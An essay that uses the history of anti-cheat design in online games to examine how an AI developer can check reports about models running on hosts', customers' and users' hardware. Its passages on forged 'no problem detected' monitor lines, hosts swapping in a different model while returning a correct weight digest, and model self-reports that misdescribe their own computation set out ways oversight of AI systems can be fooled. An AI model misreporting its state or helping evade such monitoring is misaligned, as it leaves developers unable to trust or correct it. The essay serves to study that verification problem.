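# Client-side trust in multiplayer games and the checking of AI models run on third-party hardware

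## What it means to rely on a report from someone else's computer

In an online shooting game, each player's computer runs a program called the client, which draws the game on the screen and sends the player's key presses to the game company's server. Many such games send every client the positions of all opponents, including those behind walls, so that it can draw them without delay when they step into view. Until then, the company relies on the client to keep them off the screen. But the computer belongs to the player, who can find every opponent by altering the client or running another program that reads its memory.

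The organisation that trained an AI model, its developer, is in a related position when the model runs on a customer's server. Suppose a bank runs a licensed language model on machines in its own building, next to a monitoring program that screens each answer for signs of misuse. Every night the server sends the developer the message "no problem detected". The developer has seen neither the questions nor the answers. It would receive the same message whether the report was accurate or came from a monitor that crashed that morning, a server running an older model than the developer supposes, or a script that an employee wrote to print the message every night.

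Game companies have dealt with computers they do not control since the 1980s. Their most effective approach has been to compute the outcome of play on their own servers, so that they rely little on what a player's machine reports. It is less clear whether an AI developer can do something similar. That depends a good deal on what the developer wants to know and where the model is running.

### Clients, servers, developers and operators

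A game's server is the machine all the clients connect to, and the work can be divided between server and clients in several ways. Gambetta recommends the strictest division in *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, a tutorial for game programmers. The clients send only their inputs, the server runs the game, and the clients display the results it sends back. This makes the server authoritative, meaning that it computes the official state of the game itself and overrides any client whose state differs.

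Two examples from the tutorial show how this limits cheating. A player can hack a client so that its local copy of the player's health reads 10,000 percent, but if the server's record is 10 percent, the character still dies at the next attack. Position works similarly. A client allowed to report its own position could send the coordinates (10,10) and, a second later, (20,10), having gone through a wall or moved faster than everybody else. So the client instead sends a request to move one square to the right, and the server calculates that the player is now at (11,10). The player can falsify very little this way, because the client reports only what the player wants to do and no facts about the game.

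Waiting for the server's reply causes a noticeable delay. Gambetta puts a good connection at about 50 milliseconds each way, so the character moves a tenth of a second after the player presses the key. Fast games therefore tend to send the client more information in advance, including some that its player should not have.

Training an AI model produces its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference means running the trained model on an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. During inference, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which are different for every input and which ordinary users never see. Telemetry is the data that a running system sends back about itself.

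The operator is whoever controls the hardware, such as a hosting company, a customer or the owner of a phone. The developer and the operator are often different parties, even in ordinary use. For instance, OpenAI trains the GPT models, but customers can also rent them through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models (OpenAI, 2026).

Most of the strongest models are closed, which means users can send them questions but cannot obtain the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately or customise it, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of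 open source asks for. Some open models are still among the most capable. In the capability ranking that Mozilla reproduces from 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

### Secrecy and integrity

In the shooting game, the player reads information that the server sent to the player's machine but did not mean the player to see, which is a failure of secrecy. In the bank example, if the nightly line is untrue, the bank's server sends a false report to a party that relies on it, which is a failure of integrity.

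Players can gain access to hidden information and send false data independently of each other. A player who sees through walls may aim better while sending only genuine key presses, so a server that computes every shot correctly will register nothing wrong. A player who sets a health value to 10,000 percent sends false data without learning anything hidden.

The remedies also differ. The sender has to withhold or seal a secret beforehand, because a player who has learned an opponent's position cannot be made to forget it. The receiver of a false report can still check it afterwards against something it trusts more. An authoritative server does this checking, but that alone does not keep secrets. The server of the shooting game *Valorant* therefore both recomputes play and withholds the positions of opponents who are out of sight.

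Integrity here concerns whether a report matches what happened, whatever the operator intended. A report can be false because somebody forged it or because somebody misconfigured a machine, and the developer who receives it often cannot tell which.

AI developers face both problems. Weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies a closed model's weights can run it without paying and without the developer's safeguards. Keeping the weights from the operator is a secrecy problem, like hiding from a player the opponents who are behind a wall. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, which covers Google's Gemini models on customers' premises, points readers to training on how to protect weights and prompts while a machine is using them. The method combines sealed virtual machines with remote attestation, in which a hardware chip signs a statement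 of what software a machine has loaded.

Even if the operator can't read any of the weights, the developer still doesn't know whether a report of "no problem detected" is true. With an open-weight model, the weights are already public, but the developer still doesn't know which model a particular host used to produce an answer, whether the monitor ran, or whether the log is complete. These are questions of integrity, as is most of what a developer wants to learn from a remote machine.

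Customers also have prompts to keep secret. A bank or hospital often runs a model on its own premises so that outsiders, including the developer, cannot read its prompts. The more effectively this arrangement hides them, the more the developer depends on reports from the customer's machine.

### Three places where a model runs outside its developer's control

The first is a hosting company's servers running open weights. An example is Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes the weights for anyone to download, and hosting companies use them to sell access to the model. The host receives the inputs and keeps whatever logs it chooses. Moonshot sees none of this traffic unless the host or a customer shares it.

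The host also decides how to run the model. The programmer Simon Willison points out that anyone running open weights has to choose the serving software and how much to quantize the weights (store them with less numerical precision to save memory). Most AI labs leave quantization to others, and Willison notes that a customer who knows a host's quantization may still be unable to predict how well the hosted model will perform.

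These choices have visible effects. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how users kept reporting odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of the cases came from wrongly set decoding parameters, the settings that govern how the model picks each next word. In a subtler case, the developer saw a stark contrast between a third-party service's results and those of its own service on the same evaluation. After testing various providers, it concluded that such differences were widespread. A host could cause them without being dishonest, but if a customer paid for K2 Thinking and got something measurably worse, the label was still misleading.

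In a second setting, a closed model's weights sit on machines in the customer's own data centre. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), customers can now run Anthropic's model Claude on their own premises through AWS AI Factories. The customer supplies space and power, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and runs the machines. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Turkish bank Akbank, an early customer, is using the product for customer support and to improve its risk management algorithms.

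It is not obvious who the operator is in this case, because Amazon manages the machines but the customer keeps them in its own locked facility. Amazon says that its hardware prevents its own staff from accessing what the machines process, and that model providers cannot access customer content. By that account, prompts and answers stay with the customer, and Anthropic, which trained the model, cannot read them. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes a continuing link to Amazon's public cloud for management, separate from the part of the system that handles customer data, so some information about the machines can still leave the building.

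Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a different division of roles, in which the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware and Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. This puts the developer closer to the position of a game company, whose client runs on a player's computer. Google also sells a fully disconnected version on hardware that it supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). No telemetry leaves such an installation over a network, so the developer receives a report only when somebody physically brings one out.

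The logs themselves are now disputed, including for models that customers reach through the cloud. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports a fight between the two companies over "zero data retention", the promise that a developer will keep no copy of a customer's prompts and answers. Developers have a reason to want those records. Some attempted misuse of AI models involves credentials stolen from business customers, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic planned to start storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, in phases from autumn 2026. This gives the customer privacy, but it also gives the customer control of any evidence that someone has misused its account.

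Phones and laptops are the remaining setting, and the one most like a game client. In 2026 Apple introduced an on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion parameters. The complete model sits in the device's flash memory, its permanent storage, and the device uses only 1 to 4 billion of the parameters at a time, depending on the request. The owner of the phone thus physically possesses all the weights, though in a form that Apple's operating system manages and that few owners could do anything with. The inputs start on the phone, and so does any record of them. Apple can learn how the model handled a particular request only from what the phone sends. (Apple's larger models run on servers, so not everything a user asks stays on the device.)

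The developer has even less control when someone runs downloaded open weights on a laptop. Willison runs models this way on a Mac and chooses the software and the quantization. The user holds the weights, inputs and logs, and the developer may not know the copy exists.

### What a remote machine can send back

In any of these settings the developer, or a customer who has rented the model from a host, may receive several kinds of report:

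- Outputs, meaning the answers the model produced, either all of them or a sample.
- The model version: a name, a number, or a short code computed from the file of weights.
- Logs of what happened, such as the time and length of each request, any errors, the tools the model used, and sometimes the full text.
- Monitor scores. A monitor is a separate program, often a smaller model, that rates an input, an answer or a set of activations for something the developer worries about. "No problem detected" is a monitor score boiled down to one line.
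- Activations, either in full or as an activation fingerprint, a short summary that a checker can compare with its own run of the model.
- Self-reports, in which the model states in words how it reached an answer or what is going on inside it.

Existing telemetry mostly records less than this list suggests. Google Cloud publishes the measurements that its on-premises Gemini product collects and exports. They include the number of successful requests, the number of distinct users, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), and the time until the first token appears. They also include the power draw, temperature, utilisation and error counts of the graphics processors that do the computing. Logging is always on. An engineer could use these measurements to tell whether the service is healthy and how heavily people are using it. But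 none of them records what anybody asked, what the model answered, or what its activations were, so they could be much the same whether a server was helping with fraud or with spreadsheets.

The software around a model produces its log entries and version numbers, which can be false if that software is faulty or somebody has changed them. A model's self-report can be false for the same reasons, since the operator handles it like any other output text. But it can also misdescribe the computation that produced it, even if it reaches the developer exactly as the model wrote it.

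## Why a client cannot vouch for itself in Habitat and Quake

### Habitat's rule

Game programmers had to decide how far to trust a remote computer as early as 1985, when Lucasfilm Games began work on Habitat, one of the first online worlds. It was built for QuantumLink, an online service for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. Each player controlled a cartoon figure in a shared town, where figures could talk, trade, and rob or shoot one another. The player's computer, which the designers called the frontend, drew the scene and sent requests to a central machine, the backend. The backend kept the official state of the world and sent updates to nearby players.

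Morningstar and Farmer (1990), two of Habitat's designers, give the rule they worked by in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*: "The backend shall not assume the validity of anything a player computer tells it." They compare tampering with a single-player game to cheating at solitaire, since it affects nobody else. In a shared world, tampering harms other players, who may never find out about it.

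Habitat's designers left out contests of skill because they could not trust the frontend to judge them. In the video games of the time, fights depended on dexterity with the joystick, and the machine the joystick was plugged into decided whether a blow had landed. Habitat ran over slow telephone lines with an unpredictable delay of up to five seconds on each message, so the backend could hardly have followed such a fight. It would have had to rely on the frontend to report hits, and a player could alter the frontend to report a hit every time.

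Habitat's designers had a rule that the backend should not trust the frontend, but they broke it for a few features that were much easier to build with that trust and where they judged that cheating would do no real harm. Players altered their software to cheat in exactly those places, although this meant picking through about 100 kilobytes of dense machine code. QuantumLink had warned the designers that some of its users already did this sort of thing.

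Another incident during the pilot test came from prices that the backend's designers had set wrongly. Two vending machines sold dolls for 75 tokens and crystal balls for 18,000, while pawn machines across town bought them for 100 and 30,000. A few players spent the night walking back and forth to buy and resell them, and by morning the money supply had quintupled. Distrusting clients could not have helped, because every request was genuine and the backend calculated each sale correctly from the prices it had.

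### Quake's published source

On 21 December 1999, id Software published the source code of its shooting game Quake. Within days, players complained about opponents using altered clients. John Carmack, id's lead programmer, answered on Christmas Day.

Quake already followed Habitat's rule in most respects. In comments from the same month, collected in the *John Carmack Archive* (2008), Carmack explained that the server was authoritative, so no client could declare an opponent dead or give itself endless ammunition. Some of the altered clients instead showed players more than they were supposed to see, such as opponents around a corner. Others contained an aim bot, a program that aims and fires while the player steers.

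Habitat's designers avoided contests of dexterity because a client could report a hit that never happened. Quake's server worked out the hits itself, so a client could not invent one. But the server could not tell whether a well-aimed shot came from a person or a program, because it received the same command either way.

Carmack (1999) rejected the simplest way of admitting only unaltered clients, which is to ask each client what it is, because a hacked client "can just tell you what you want to hear".

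Having the server ask the client a more sophisticated question does not help much. In the Slashdot discussion under CmdrTaco's *Open Source Quake Causes Cheating?* (1999), a reader called Zurk suggested that the server send each client a random string. The client would combine the string with its own program code and return a digest, a short number that changes if any part of the input changes. Zurk expected an altered client to return the wrong digest because its code would be different.

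Another reader, TheCarp, saw the flaw. An altered client does not have to compute the digest from its own code, because its owner also has a copy of the genuine program and can compute the right answer from that. The random string ensures that the answer is new, but a correct answer shows only that somebody at the other end has a genuine copy, which every player has.

To do better, the genuine program would need to contain a secret that its user could not read. But Quake's licence, the GNU General Public License, required anyone who distributed a new version of the program to make the entire source available, as Shacknews' *Quake Source Released* reported. A secret inside the client would have to be published too.

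So Carmack proposed putting the secret in two separate closed-source programs. One would run on the player's computer, start the game, and compute a digest of the program it was loading. It would then exchange encrypted messages with its counterpart on the server before the player could join. It would have to stay involved afterwards, or a cheater could take over the connection once the check was complete. Each server's owner would decide which versions of the game to accept.

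The player would still have the closed program, as Carmack acknowledged, and someone could in theory take it apart. The verifier would also not examine the device drivers, the software that connects the game to the screen and the mouse, so a cheat could work through them. "Nothing in online games is cheat-proof," Carmack wrote, though he expected his scheme to be safer than the original closed game, where people had cheated by editing a few bytes of the program file. When a project called Quake Lives refused to release its source, he pledged to pay for lawyers to enforce the licence, as Hong (2000) reported in *Carmack Promises Action*. In that dispute he described the protection that closed programs give as "really only a level of obfuscation".

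Netrek, an older space game, had used a scheme like this for years. Its source was public, but trusted volunteers compiled approved copies of the client with a scrambled secret key inside. Dave Ahn, who maintained the scheme, wrote in Jones's newsgroup thread *RSA blessing* (2001) that he had found someone could work back to the key by tracing the client's calculations step by step. In practice, he wrote, attackers had found it easier to leave an approved client intact and place another program between it and the server. One of the people who managed the keys admitted on Slashdot, under *ESR on Quake 1 Open Source Troubles* (1999), that the maintainers would not know if somebody extracted a key and used it discreetly. They relied on other players to notice something odd and complain.

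Quake's remaining players also tried having the client vouch for itself. Volunteers added a closed "security" module to ezQuake, a later version of the client. The module answered other players' queries with a version number and a check code. In *ezQuake security*, Mark Olsen objected that this relied on a client to confirm that it was genuine while running on a machine "totally under the control of the user", and that no amount of hashing could fix the problem.

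By 2007 many tournaments required the module anyway. That January a member of the forum QuakeWorld.nu (2007) released a patch that disabled the module's check, giving as the reason that sound was broken in the Linux version of ezQuake. Anyone who fixed the sound had altered the program, so the module would not load and the player could not enter. The poster claimed that cheaters had at least five easier ways to get past the module. The poster obviously had a case to make, but the example is a good one because the module tested whether a file had changed, and honest players also have reasons to change files.

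### Raymond's reply

Carmack's proposal was awkward for advocates of open-source software, who had been arguing that published code is more secure. Eric Raymond defended their position in *The Case of the Quake Cheats*. He argued that a server can never reliably distinguish a genuine client from a clever simulation of correct behaviour, whether the client's source is open or closed. Publishing the code had therefore exposed a weakness that was already in the design. The server sent clients the positions of opponents early, to save on updates, and relied on the clients to hide them. Raymond argued that if Quake had been open from the beginning, its designers would have known that they could hide nothing this way and would never have considered such a design.

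The history mostly supports Raymond. *How to Hurt the Hackers* (Pritchard, July 2000) dates the first aiming programs for Quake to "a couple of years" earlier, well before the source release. A former competitive player in CmdrTaco's thread recalled altered maps and character models from the game's heyday, which nobody had needed the source to make. But closed source did make cheating harder. Carmack expected lots of people to cheat if they only had to edit and recompile a file, and far fewer if they first had to decipher the network traffic. Raymond's argument does not address this difference, which presumably mattered a good deal to people playing at the time.

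Raymond's claim about the design is less convincing. Carmack read the essay in draft and told him that the server could have withheld the extra positions if every connection had a steady delay below 100 milliseconds. But players were using modems with delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds, and on those a game built that way "just plain wouldn't work". Raymond printed the comment and conceded that the choice may have been necessary. Open-source designers facing the same modems would probably have made the same choice. A commenter called CrusadeR made much the same point under Slashdot's copy of the essay.

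Aim bots are a bigger problem for Raymond's argument because they exploit no shortcut. Open Life's *Freed III*, a later account of the affair, concludes that he was wrong because the cheats, apart from seeing through walls, consisted of using a computer to play better. Raymond conceded that sending clients less information would not stop aim bots, and that Carmack's closed launcher might be a good idea for this sort of game. He also thought that open-source designers would have built bot detection into the server from the start.

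Server owners had already tried to detect aim bots. Pritchard describes an add-on that banned players whose aim was statistically too good to be true. It was controversial because a few people really do aim that well. Later aim bots included just enough error to stay under the threshold. Carmack predicted that the contest between bots and detection would end with servers misidentifying skilled humans as subtle bots.

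I think closed source had concealed a real fault, as Raymond argued, but opening the source earlier would not have removed it.

### Software that watches the client

If the client cannot vouch for itself, a company might install a second program to watch it. In 2008 the game designer Raph Koster, in *How to hack an MMO*, considered what that achieves. He began from a maxim in his earlier list, *The Laws of Online World Design*: "The client is in the hands of the enemy." (People often credit him with the phrase, but he thinks others had it first, possibly the designer Kelton Flinn.)

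Koster's main example was Warden, which Blizzard ran alongside its online game World of Warcraft. Warden looked for foreign code in the game's memory, compared the titles of open windows with a list of known cheats, and inspected the code of other running programs. Because it ran on the player's computer, Koster wrote, Warden was also in the hands of the enemy, and a player could in theory alter it, alter the programs it inspected, or filter its reports to Blizzard. Programs for watching Warden already existed, and Blizzard had responded by producing many different versions of it and encrypting its reports. Koster concluded that the server has to guard against everything Warden was meant to catch. Modern anti-cheat software goes further than Warden by using security hardware in the player's machine.

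Designers know this but still trust clients. "We want to trust the client," says Koster, who explains why with the example of a game in which players search the countryside for small herbs. An altered client can reveal every herb at once, which ruins the search. The secure method would be to represent real and fake herbs identically on the player's computer and keep the record of which are real only on the server. But designers like to store most of the scenery on the player's computer in advance and send only the things that can change, such as herbs to pick, because this uses much less bandwidth, runs better and loads faster.

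Koster partly agrees with Raymond. He expects the safest virtual world to be one with open clients and public protocols, because designers who cannot hide anything have to put the decisions on the server. But he is more candid than Raymond about the drawbacks. The server would have to stream everything and verify everything it received, and no game could depend on players spotting an object or thinking quickly, since a program can do both. He said the idea was "probably" a pipe dream. When a reader asked whether faster networks would eventually solve the problem, another answered that companies put most such improvements into better features, because security doesn't make any money.

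### What an open-weight model can report about itself

Anyone who runs an open-weight model is in the position of a Quake player after December 1999. They can retrain the model, quantize it heavily or replace it with a cheaper one, and they can also change the software that reports which model is running. If a developer asks a hosting company's server for its model version, a host that has switched to a smaller model can still reply "Kimi K2.6". Asking for a digest of the weights file has the same weakness as Zurk's proposal. The genuine weights are public, so a host can compute the correct digest from a downloaded copy while serving customers a different model. A host can also send a status message such as "monitor active" when no monitor is running.

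A host's reports of its own version are still worth collecting. A host that installs the wrong version by mistake will probably report that version, and the developer can point out the error. But a dishonest host can send the same correct version string as a careful one, so the string counts as evidence only if it matches something the host doesn't control.

The Quake server computed the results of play, so it could work quite well without identifying each player's client. By contrast, the host of an AI model does the main computation itself. The host's output is the answer the customer is paying for, and the developer has no authoritative copy of that answer on its own server.

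## Strategy games that store the whole map on every computer

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and move armies at the same time on a shared map. Most have a "fog of war", so a player sees only the areas near their own units. Much of the skill lies in guessing what the opponent is doing out of sight, so a program that removes the fog, known as a map hack, gives its user a big advantage.

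Quake's server sent each client a little more than its player was supposed to see. Many strategy games go much further and store the entire game state, including every hidden unit, on every player's computer.

### Why every computer runs the whole game

Age of Empires shows where this design came from. Its programmers started on the multiplayer code in 1996 and wanted it to support eight players over 28.8 kilobit modems. Bettner and Terrano (2001) explain in *1500 Archers on a 28.8* that sending even a few facts about each unit, such as its position, direction and damage, would have limited the game to 250 moving units, far fewer than the programmers wanted.

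The players' computers sent each other only the players' commands, and each computer ran the same complete simulation. If every copy starts from the same map and carries out the same commands at the same moment, every copy should reach the same result. Even chance events match, because the copies generate their random numbers from the same starting value. Turns lasted about 200 milliseconds, and each command took effect two turns after the player gave it, so that it had time to reach every computer. Players did not notice delays of up to 250 milliseconds.

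Sending only players' commands saves a lot of traffic. A typical Age of Empires player gave one command every 1.5 to 2 seconds. By contrast, saved games from Supreme Commander, a later game with the same design, took up 50 to 200 megabytes, according to *Synchronous RTS Engines 2* (2011) by forrestthewoods, a programmer who worked with the game's engine. The *netcode overview* for Recoil, an open-source engine that still works this way, describes a player who tells a factory to build a unit and to repeat the order. Those two commands produce a growing army with no further messages.

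A computer cannot simulate a battle on the far side of the map without knowing which units are there, so it has to store every unit on the map and leave some off the screen.

StarCraft II, released in 2010, seems to work in much the same way. *StarCraftImage* (2024), which describes a dataset made from recorded matches, explains that the game can re-simulate a whole match from a recording of both players' actions. StarCraft II does have a central server, but the security firm Bishop Fox, in *Cheating at Online Video Games and What It Can Teach Us*, concluded from the network traffic that the server only passes messages along, so it is not authoritative.

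### Changing a unit and reading the map

Suppose a player alters her copy of Age of Empires so that her archers have twice their normal health. On her computer they survive an attack that kills them on her opponent's. The game regularly compares checksums, which are short numbers calculated from each copy's state. If the checksums differ, the game stops with an "out of sync" message. Bettner and Terrano had chosen the design to save bandwidth and counted this protection as an unexpected benefit.

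Faults can set off the check even when nobody is cheating. Bettner and Terrano describe a deer that was slightly out of place when one computer created the map. Minutes later a villager missed it with his spear, and the player had different amounts of food in the two copies of the game. The check also can't show which copy is right when only two people are playing, as forrestthewoods points out.

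The other problem is that the checksums still match if a player sends a command that the rules forbid and every copy carries it out. The programmers of Age of Empires therefore had to check that commands were valid both when sending and when receiving them. Games still need these checks. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Hearts of Iron IV Adds Multiplayer Cheat Checks in Studio Gold Update* that the strategy game's developers have started rejecting commands from players who lack permission to issue them.

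Checksums can't detect a map hack, because it only reads and displays positions already on the player's own computer, without changing the simulation. The player's computer sends the same kinds of messages as an honest player's. An opponent might suspect a player who always seems to have the right army ready, but couldn't distinguish the hack from a lucky guess.

In *OpenConflict*, Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues (2011) tested how widespread the problem was by analysing 15 games, ranging from Command & Conquer: Tiberian Sun (1999) to StarCraft II. They built a tool that could remove the fog from every game they tried it on. Each game stored its data differently, even successive Command & Conquer games, and some scrambled certain values, such as a unit's health. Neither the variety nor the scrambling gave much protection, because a game has to decode its own data to run.

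In light of the later study, which included Age of Empires III, Bettner and Terrano seem to have been too optimistic when they wrote in 2001 that the few leaks of this sort were relatively easy to fix with patches.

Bursztein and colleagues are less reliable on why the opponent's hidden units are in a player's computer memory. They describe each client as broadcasting its entire state to the others, and believed that all such games worked this way. The programmers of Age of Empires and Supreme Commander say that their games sent only commands. The difference doesn't matter for a map hack, since the units are in memory either way.

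### How OpenConflict hides the rest of the map

A server run by the game company can withhold the units a player shouldn't see, as Valorant's does. Bursztein and colleagues wanted two players' computers to do this without a server between them.

When two players, Alice and Bob, play each other, Bob's computer should send Alice's computer information about only those of his units that she can see. But Bob's computer has no information about which cells are in her view, and if her computer sent a list of them, it would reveal her army's location. OpenConflict solves this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. One list contains the cells Alice can see, and the other contains the cells where Bob has units.

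As an example, a map has five cells: a bridge, a ford, a forest, a hill and a mine. Alice can see the bridge and the hill. Bob has tanks on the hill and a factory at the mine. Alice should find out about the tanks but not the factory, and Bob should not find out which cells she is watching.

Both computers know a public code number for each cell. The bridge is 3, the hill is 6 and the mine is 12. After every calculation, the computers divide the result by 23 and keep the remainder. For example, 6 to the power of 5 is 7,776, which leaves a remainder of 2.

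1. Bob's computer chooses a secret power, 5, and raises the code of each cell he occupies to that power. The hill's 6 becomes 2 and the mine's 12 becomes 18. It uses these results as keys, encrypting the description of the tanks with 2 and that of the factory with 18. It sends Alice both encrypted messages in random order, without saying which cells they belong to.
2. Alice's computer needs the key for the hill but must not mention the hill. It chooses its own secret power, 4, and raises the hill's 6 to that power, which gives 8. It sends Bob the 8.
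3. Bob's computer raises 8 to his secret power of 5, gets 16, and sends that back.
4. Alice's computer now removes its own secret power. With these particular numbers, raising to the power of 3 undoes raising to the power of 4, and 16 to the power of 3 gives 2. That is the key to the hill, and it opens the message about the tanks.

The method works because the two computers can apply their powers in either order and get the same result. If *h* is the code for a cell, *r* is Alice's secret power and *k* is Bob's, Alice sends *h^r* and receives *h^(rk)*. She then undoes *r* to get *h^k*, the key Bob would use for that cell.

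Alice's computer does the same for the bridge and gets 13. That number opens neither message, so Bob has nothing at the bridge. Alice also has the encrypted message about the factory, but she can't open it without the number 18, which she can get only by asking about the mine. The players then swap roles so that Bob can see any of Alice's units that are in his view.

Without knowing Alice's secret power, Bob's computer cannot work out from the number 8 which cell she meant. She could also have produced 8 from the bridge's code with a power of 10, or from the mine's code with a power of 8.

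With numbers this small, Alice could find Bob's secret by trying every possibility. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, which makes the same search take far longer. Bursztein and colleagues estimated that it would take their test machine 3,200 years. They chose weaker cryptography than a bank would use because most StarCraft II matches end within half an hour, and an army's position is no longer useful soon afterwards.

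Bob could still count Alice's requests to estimate how much of the map she can see, and Alice could count his messages to estimate the size of his army. Each player can hide the true counts by adding meaningless requests or messages. Alice's computer can also request a whole block of cells at once, which cut the number of requests roughly sixfold.

### Whether it was fast enough

Bursztein and colleagues analysed 1,000 StarCraft II replays to find out how much work a real match would involve. The replays came from expert players, all of whom made more than 120 actions a minute. The players typically had no more than 150 units, counting buildings, and saw no more than about 4,500 cells at once, on maps of 24,320 to 36,864 cells. The unit and visible-cell counts are probably overestimates, because the program that reconstructed the matches kept units alive when it couldn't determine whether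 they had died.

With standard cryptographic components, each player's computer would have needed about 750 milliseconds per update, far too long for a fast game. Age of Empires players began to notice a delay at around 500 milliseconds. The researchers switched to a faster curve with smaller numbers and reported a computing time of 22 milliseconds on one processor core at the peak of a typical game.

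The two figures are for different workloads, though. The 750 milliseconds is for 200 blocks of visible cells and 150 units, and covers only the slowest part of the calculation. In the paper's timings, the complete optimised method takes 8 or 9 milliseconds at about that size, and reaches 22 only with 500 blocks and 400 units. So the improvement was greater than a comparison of 750 with 22 suggests. Even 22 milliseconds would fit easily into one of Age of Empires' 200-millisecond turns.

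### Players who do not follow the protocol

OpenConflict is secure only if Alice's computer follows the protocol, though she may read everything in its memory. Cryptographers call such a participant "honest but curious".

Alice could break the protocol by altering her client to request information about the mine, which she cannot see. Bob's computer would answer, because the method prevents it from detecting which cell she requested. She could request every cell on the map this way. Bob might notice the number of requests, but Alice could claim that the extra ones were the meaningless requests that protect honest players.

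OpenConflict also loses the protection that Age of Empires got from simulating the whole game on every player's computer. Alice's computer no longer simulates Bob's hidden units, so it cannot detect whether he gives himself ten extra tanks behind the fog. Bursztein and colleagues write that to stop this during play, every player would have to verify everyone else's actions in zero knowledge, meaning without learning what those actions were. They considered this quite difficult.

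They suggest checking after the match instead. Each client would sign its messages and, perhaps every ten seconds, send the other players a commitment to its recent actions. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the actions but would no longer match if the player later changed the record. At the end, each client would send a central server the commitments it had received and a readable record of its own actions. The server would check the records against the commitments and the game's rules, and could deny a cheater the win.

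The clients would also commit in advance to the source of their random numbers. The server could then check whether they had followed the set-intersection protocol, which should expose a player who had asked about cells out of view. But the check would come too late to stop the player from using the information during the match. The researchers also only outlined the idea and left its many practical difficulties for later work.

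No commercial game appears to have adopted OpenConflict. The project's web page, *Openconflict preventing real time map hacks in online games*, lists slides, a demonstration video and a best student paper award, but no game that uses the system. One likely reason is that changing a finished game takes a lot of work. Bishop Fox judged that removing hidden information from players' computers in StarCraft II would mean redoing almost every part of the game. Blizzard also sued the developers of ValiantChaos, a StarCraft II map hack, according to an article from York University.

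### What this means for model weights

Bishop Fox concludes from StarCraft II that no way of storing information lets a person's computer read it without letting the person read it too. The same reasoning applies to an AI model on an operator's machine. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk, but the machine has to decrypt them to compute an answer, much as a strategy game has to unscramble a unit's health. The developer should therefore assume that the operator can read whatever reaches the machine, including the weights, unless something physical prevents it, such as a processor built to keep its owner from reading the data inside.

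OpenConflict avoids the problem by not giving Alice's computer the keys to information it does not need. Her computer can draw her screen without any data about the factory at the mine. A developer can't withhold a model's weights in the same way, because the operator's machine needs them to run the model.

An operator who has copied every weight may still send back an accurate log, so whether the operator's reports are true is a separate question from whether the weights have been copied.

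## How Valorant's server recomputes play and withholds positions

Valorant is a five-on-five shooting game that Riot Games released in June 2020. For much of a match, one player watches a corner while an opponent decides when to come around it, and most weapons can kill with a single well-placed shot. A player who could see through the corner, or report a hit that never happened, would spoil the match for everyone else.

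In the strategy games, every computer held the whole map, and no central machine decided which copy was right. Valorant's central server itself works out the result of every move and shot. It also withholds the positions of most hidden opponents from the player's computer.

### One move

Waiting for the server's reply to every key press is too slow for this kind of game. Bernier (2001), in *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization*, notes that many military simulations avoid the delay by letting clients report their own results, because the simulations' owners trust every client. Half-Life, a shooting game he worked on, needed a compromise called client-side prediction, which Valorant also uses. The client calculates the likely result of each key press and shows it immediately, while the server calculates the official result.

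The two calculations have to agree, so Riot runs both in fixed steps, 128 a second, however fast the player's computer draws the picture. deWet and Straily, two of Valorant's technical leads, explain that the length of a step affects the result. Suppose a character starts from rest and accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, and the program updates the speed first and then the position. One step of 10 milliseconds moves the character 1 millimetre, but two steps of 5 milliseconds move it only 0.75 millimetres. Without fixed steps, these differences would add up, and an honest player with a slow computer would gradually drift away from the server's version.

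Here is what happens when a player runs forward:

1. Her client calculates its step 239, shows her slightly further forward and keeps a copy of the move.
2. It sends the server her inputs and the position it calculated.
3. The server puts the move in a short queue. It numbers its own steps differently, and has matched her step 239 to its step 400.
4. At step 400 the server carries out the same inputs, starting from where its own copy of her character stands, and compares the two end positions.
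5. If they match, the server confirms the move. If they don't, it sends a correction, and her client puts the character in the official position and recalculates any later moves from there.

The comparison follows Epic Games' *Understanding Networked Movement in the Character Movement Component for Unreal Engine*, the manual for the engine Riot used to build Valorant. Riot has modified the engine, so some details may differ.

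The server uses the position the client reports only to find disagreements. If she altered her client to report a position on the far side of a wall, the server would still start from her official position, stop her at the wall and send her back. Speeding up her computer's clock would not make her run faster, because the standard Unreal software relies mostly on the server's clock. The software also ignores very small differences, since constant corrections would use up bandwidth.

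Most disagreements have innocent causes, such as a message that arrives late. The server can't wait for one player without holding up the other nine, so it assumes that she is still pressing the same keys and records that guess as what happened. If she had let go, the record is wrong about her keys but still stands, and her own view jumps slightly when the correction arrives. The other players notice nothing.

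### One shot

A shot is more complicated because the player aims at a slightly out-of-date picture. In Bernier's example, an opponent runs across the screen at 500 units a second. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the player would have to aim 50 units ahead of the opponent, and that distance would vary with the connection's delay.

Valorant's server avoids this by rewinding the match. It keeps a record of everyone's recent positions, and the client sends the exact moment it was displaying when the player fired. As Reid describes in *VALORANT's foundation is Unreal Engine*, the server then rules out characters who were nowhere near the line of fire and returns the others to their positions and poses at that moment. It checks whether the shot hit any of them, works out the damage and returns them to their current positions and poses.

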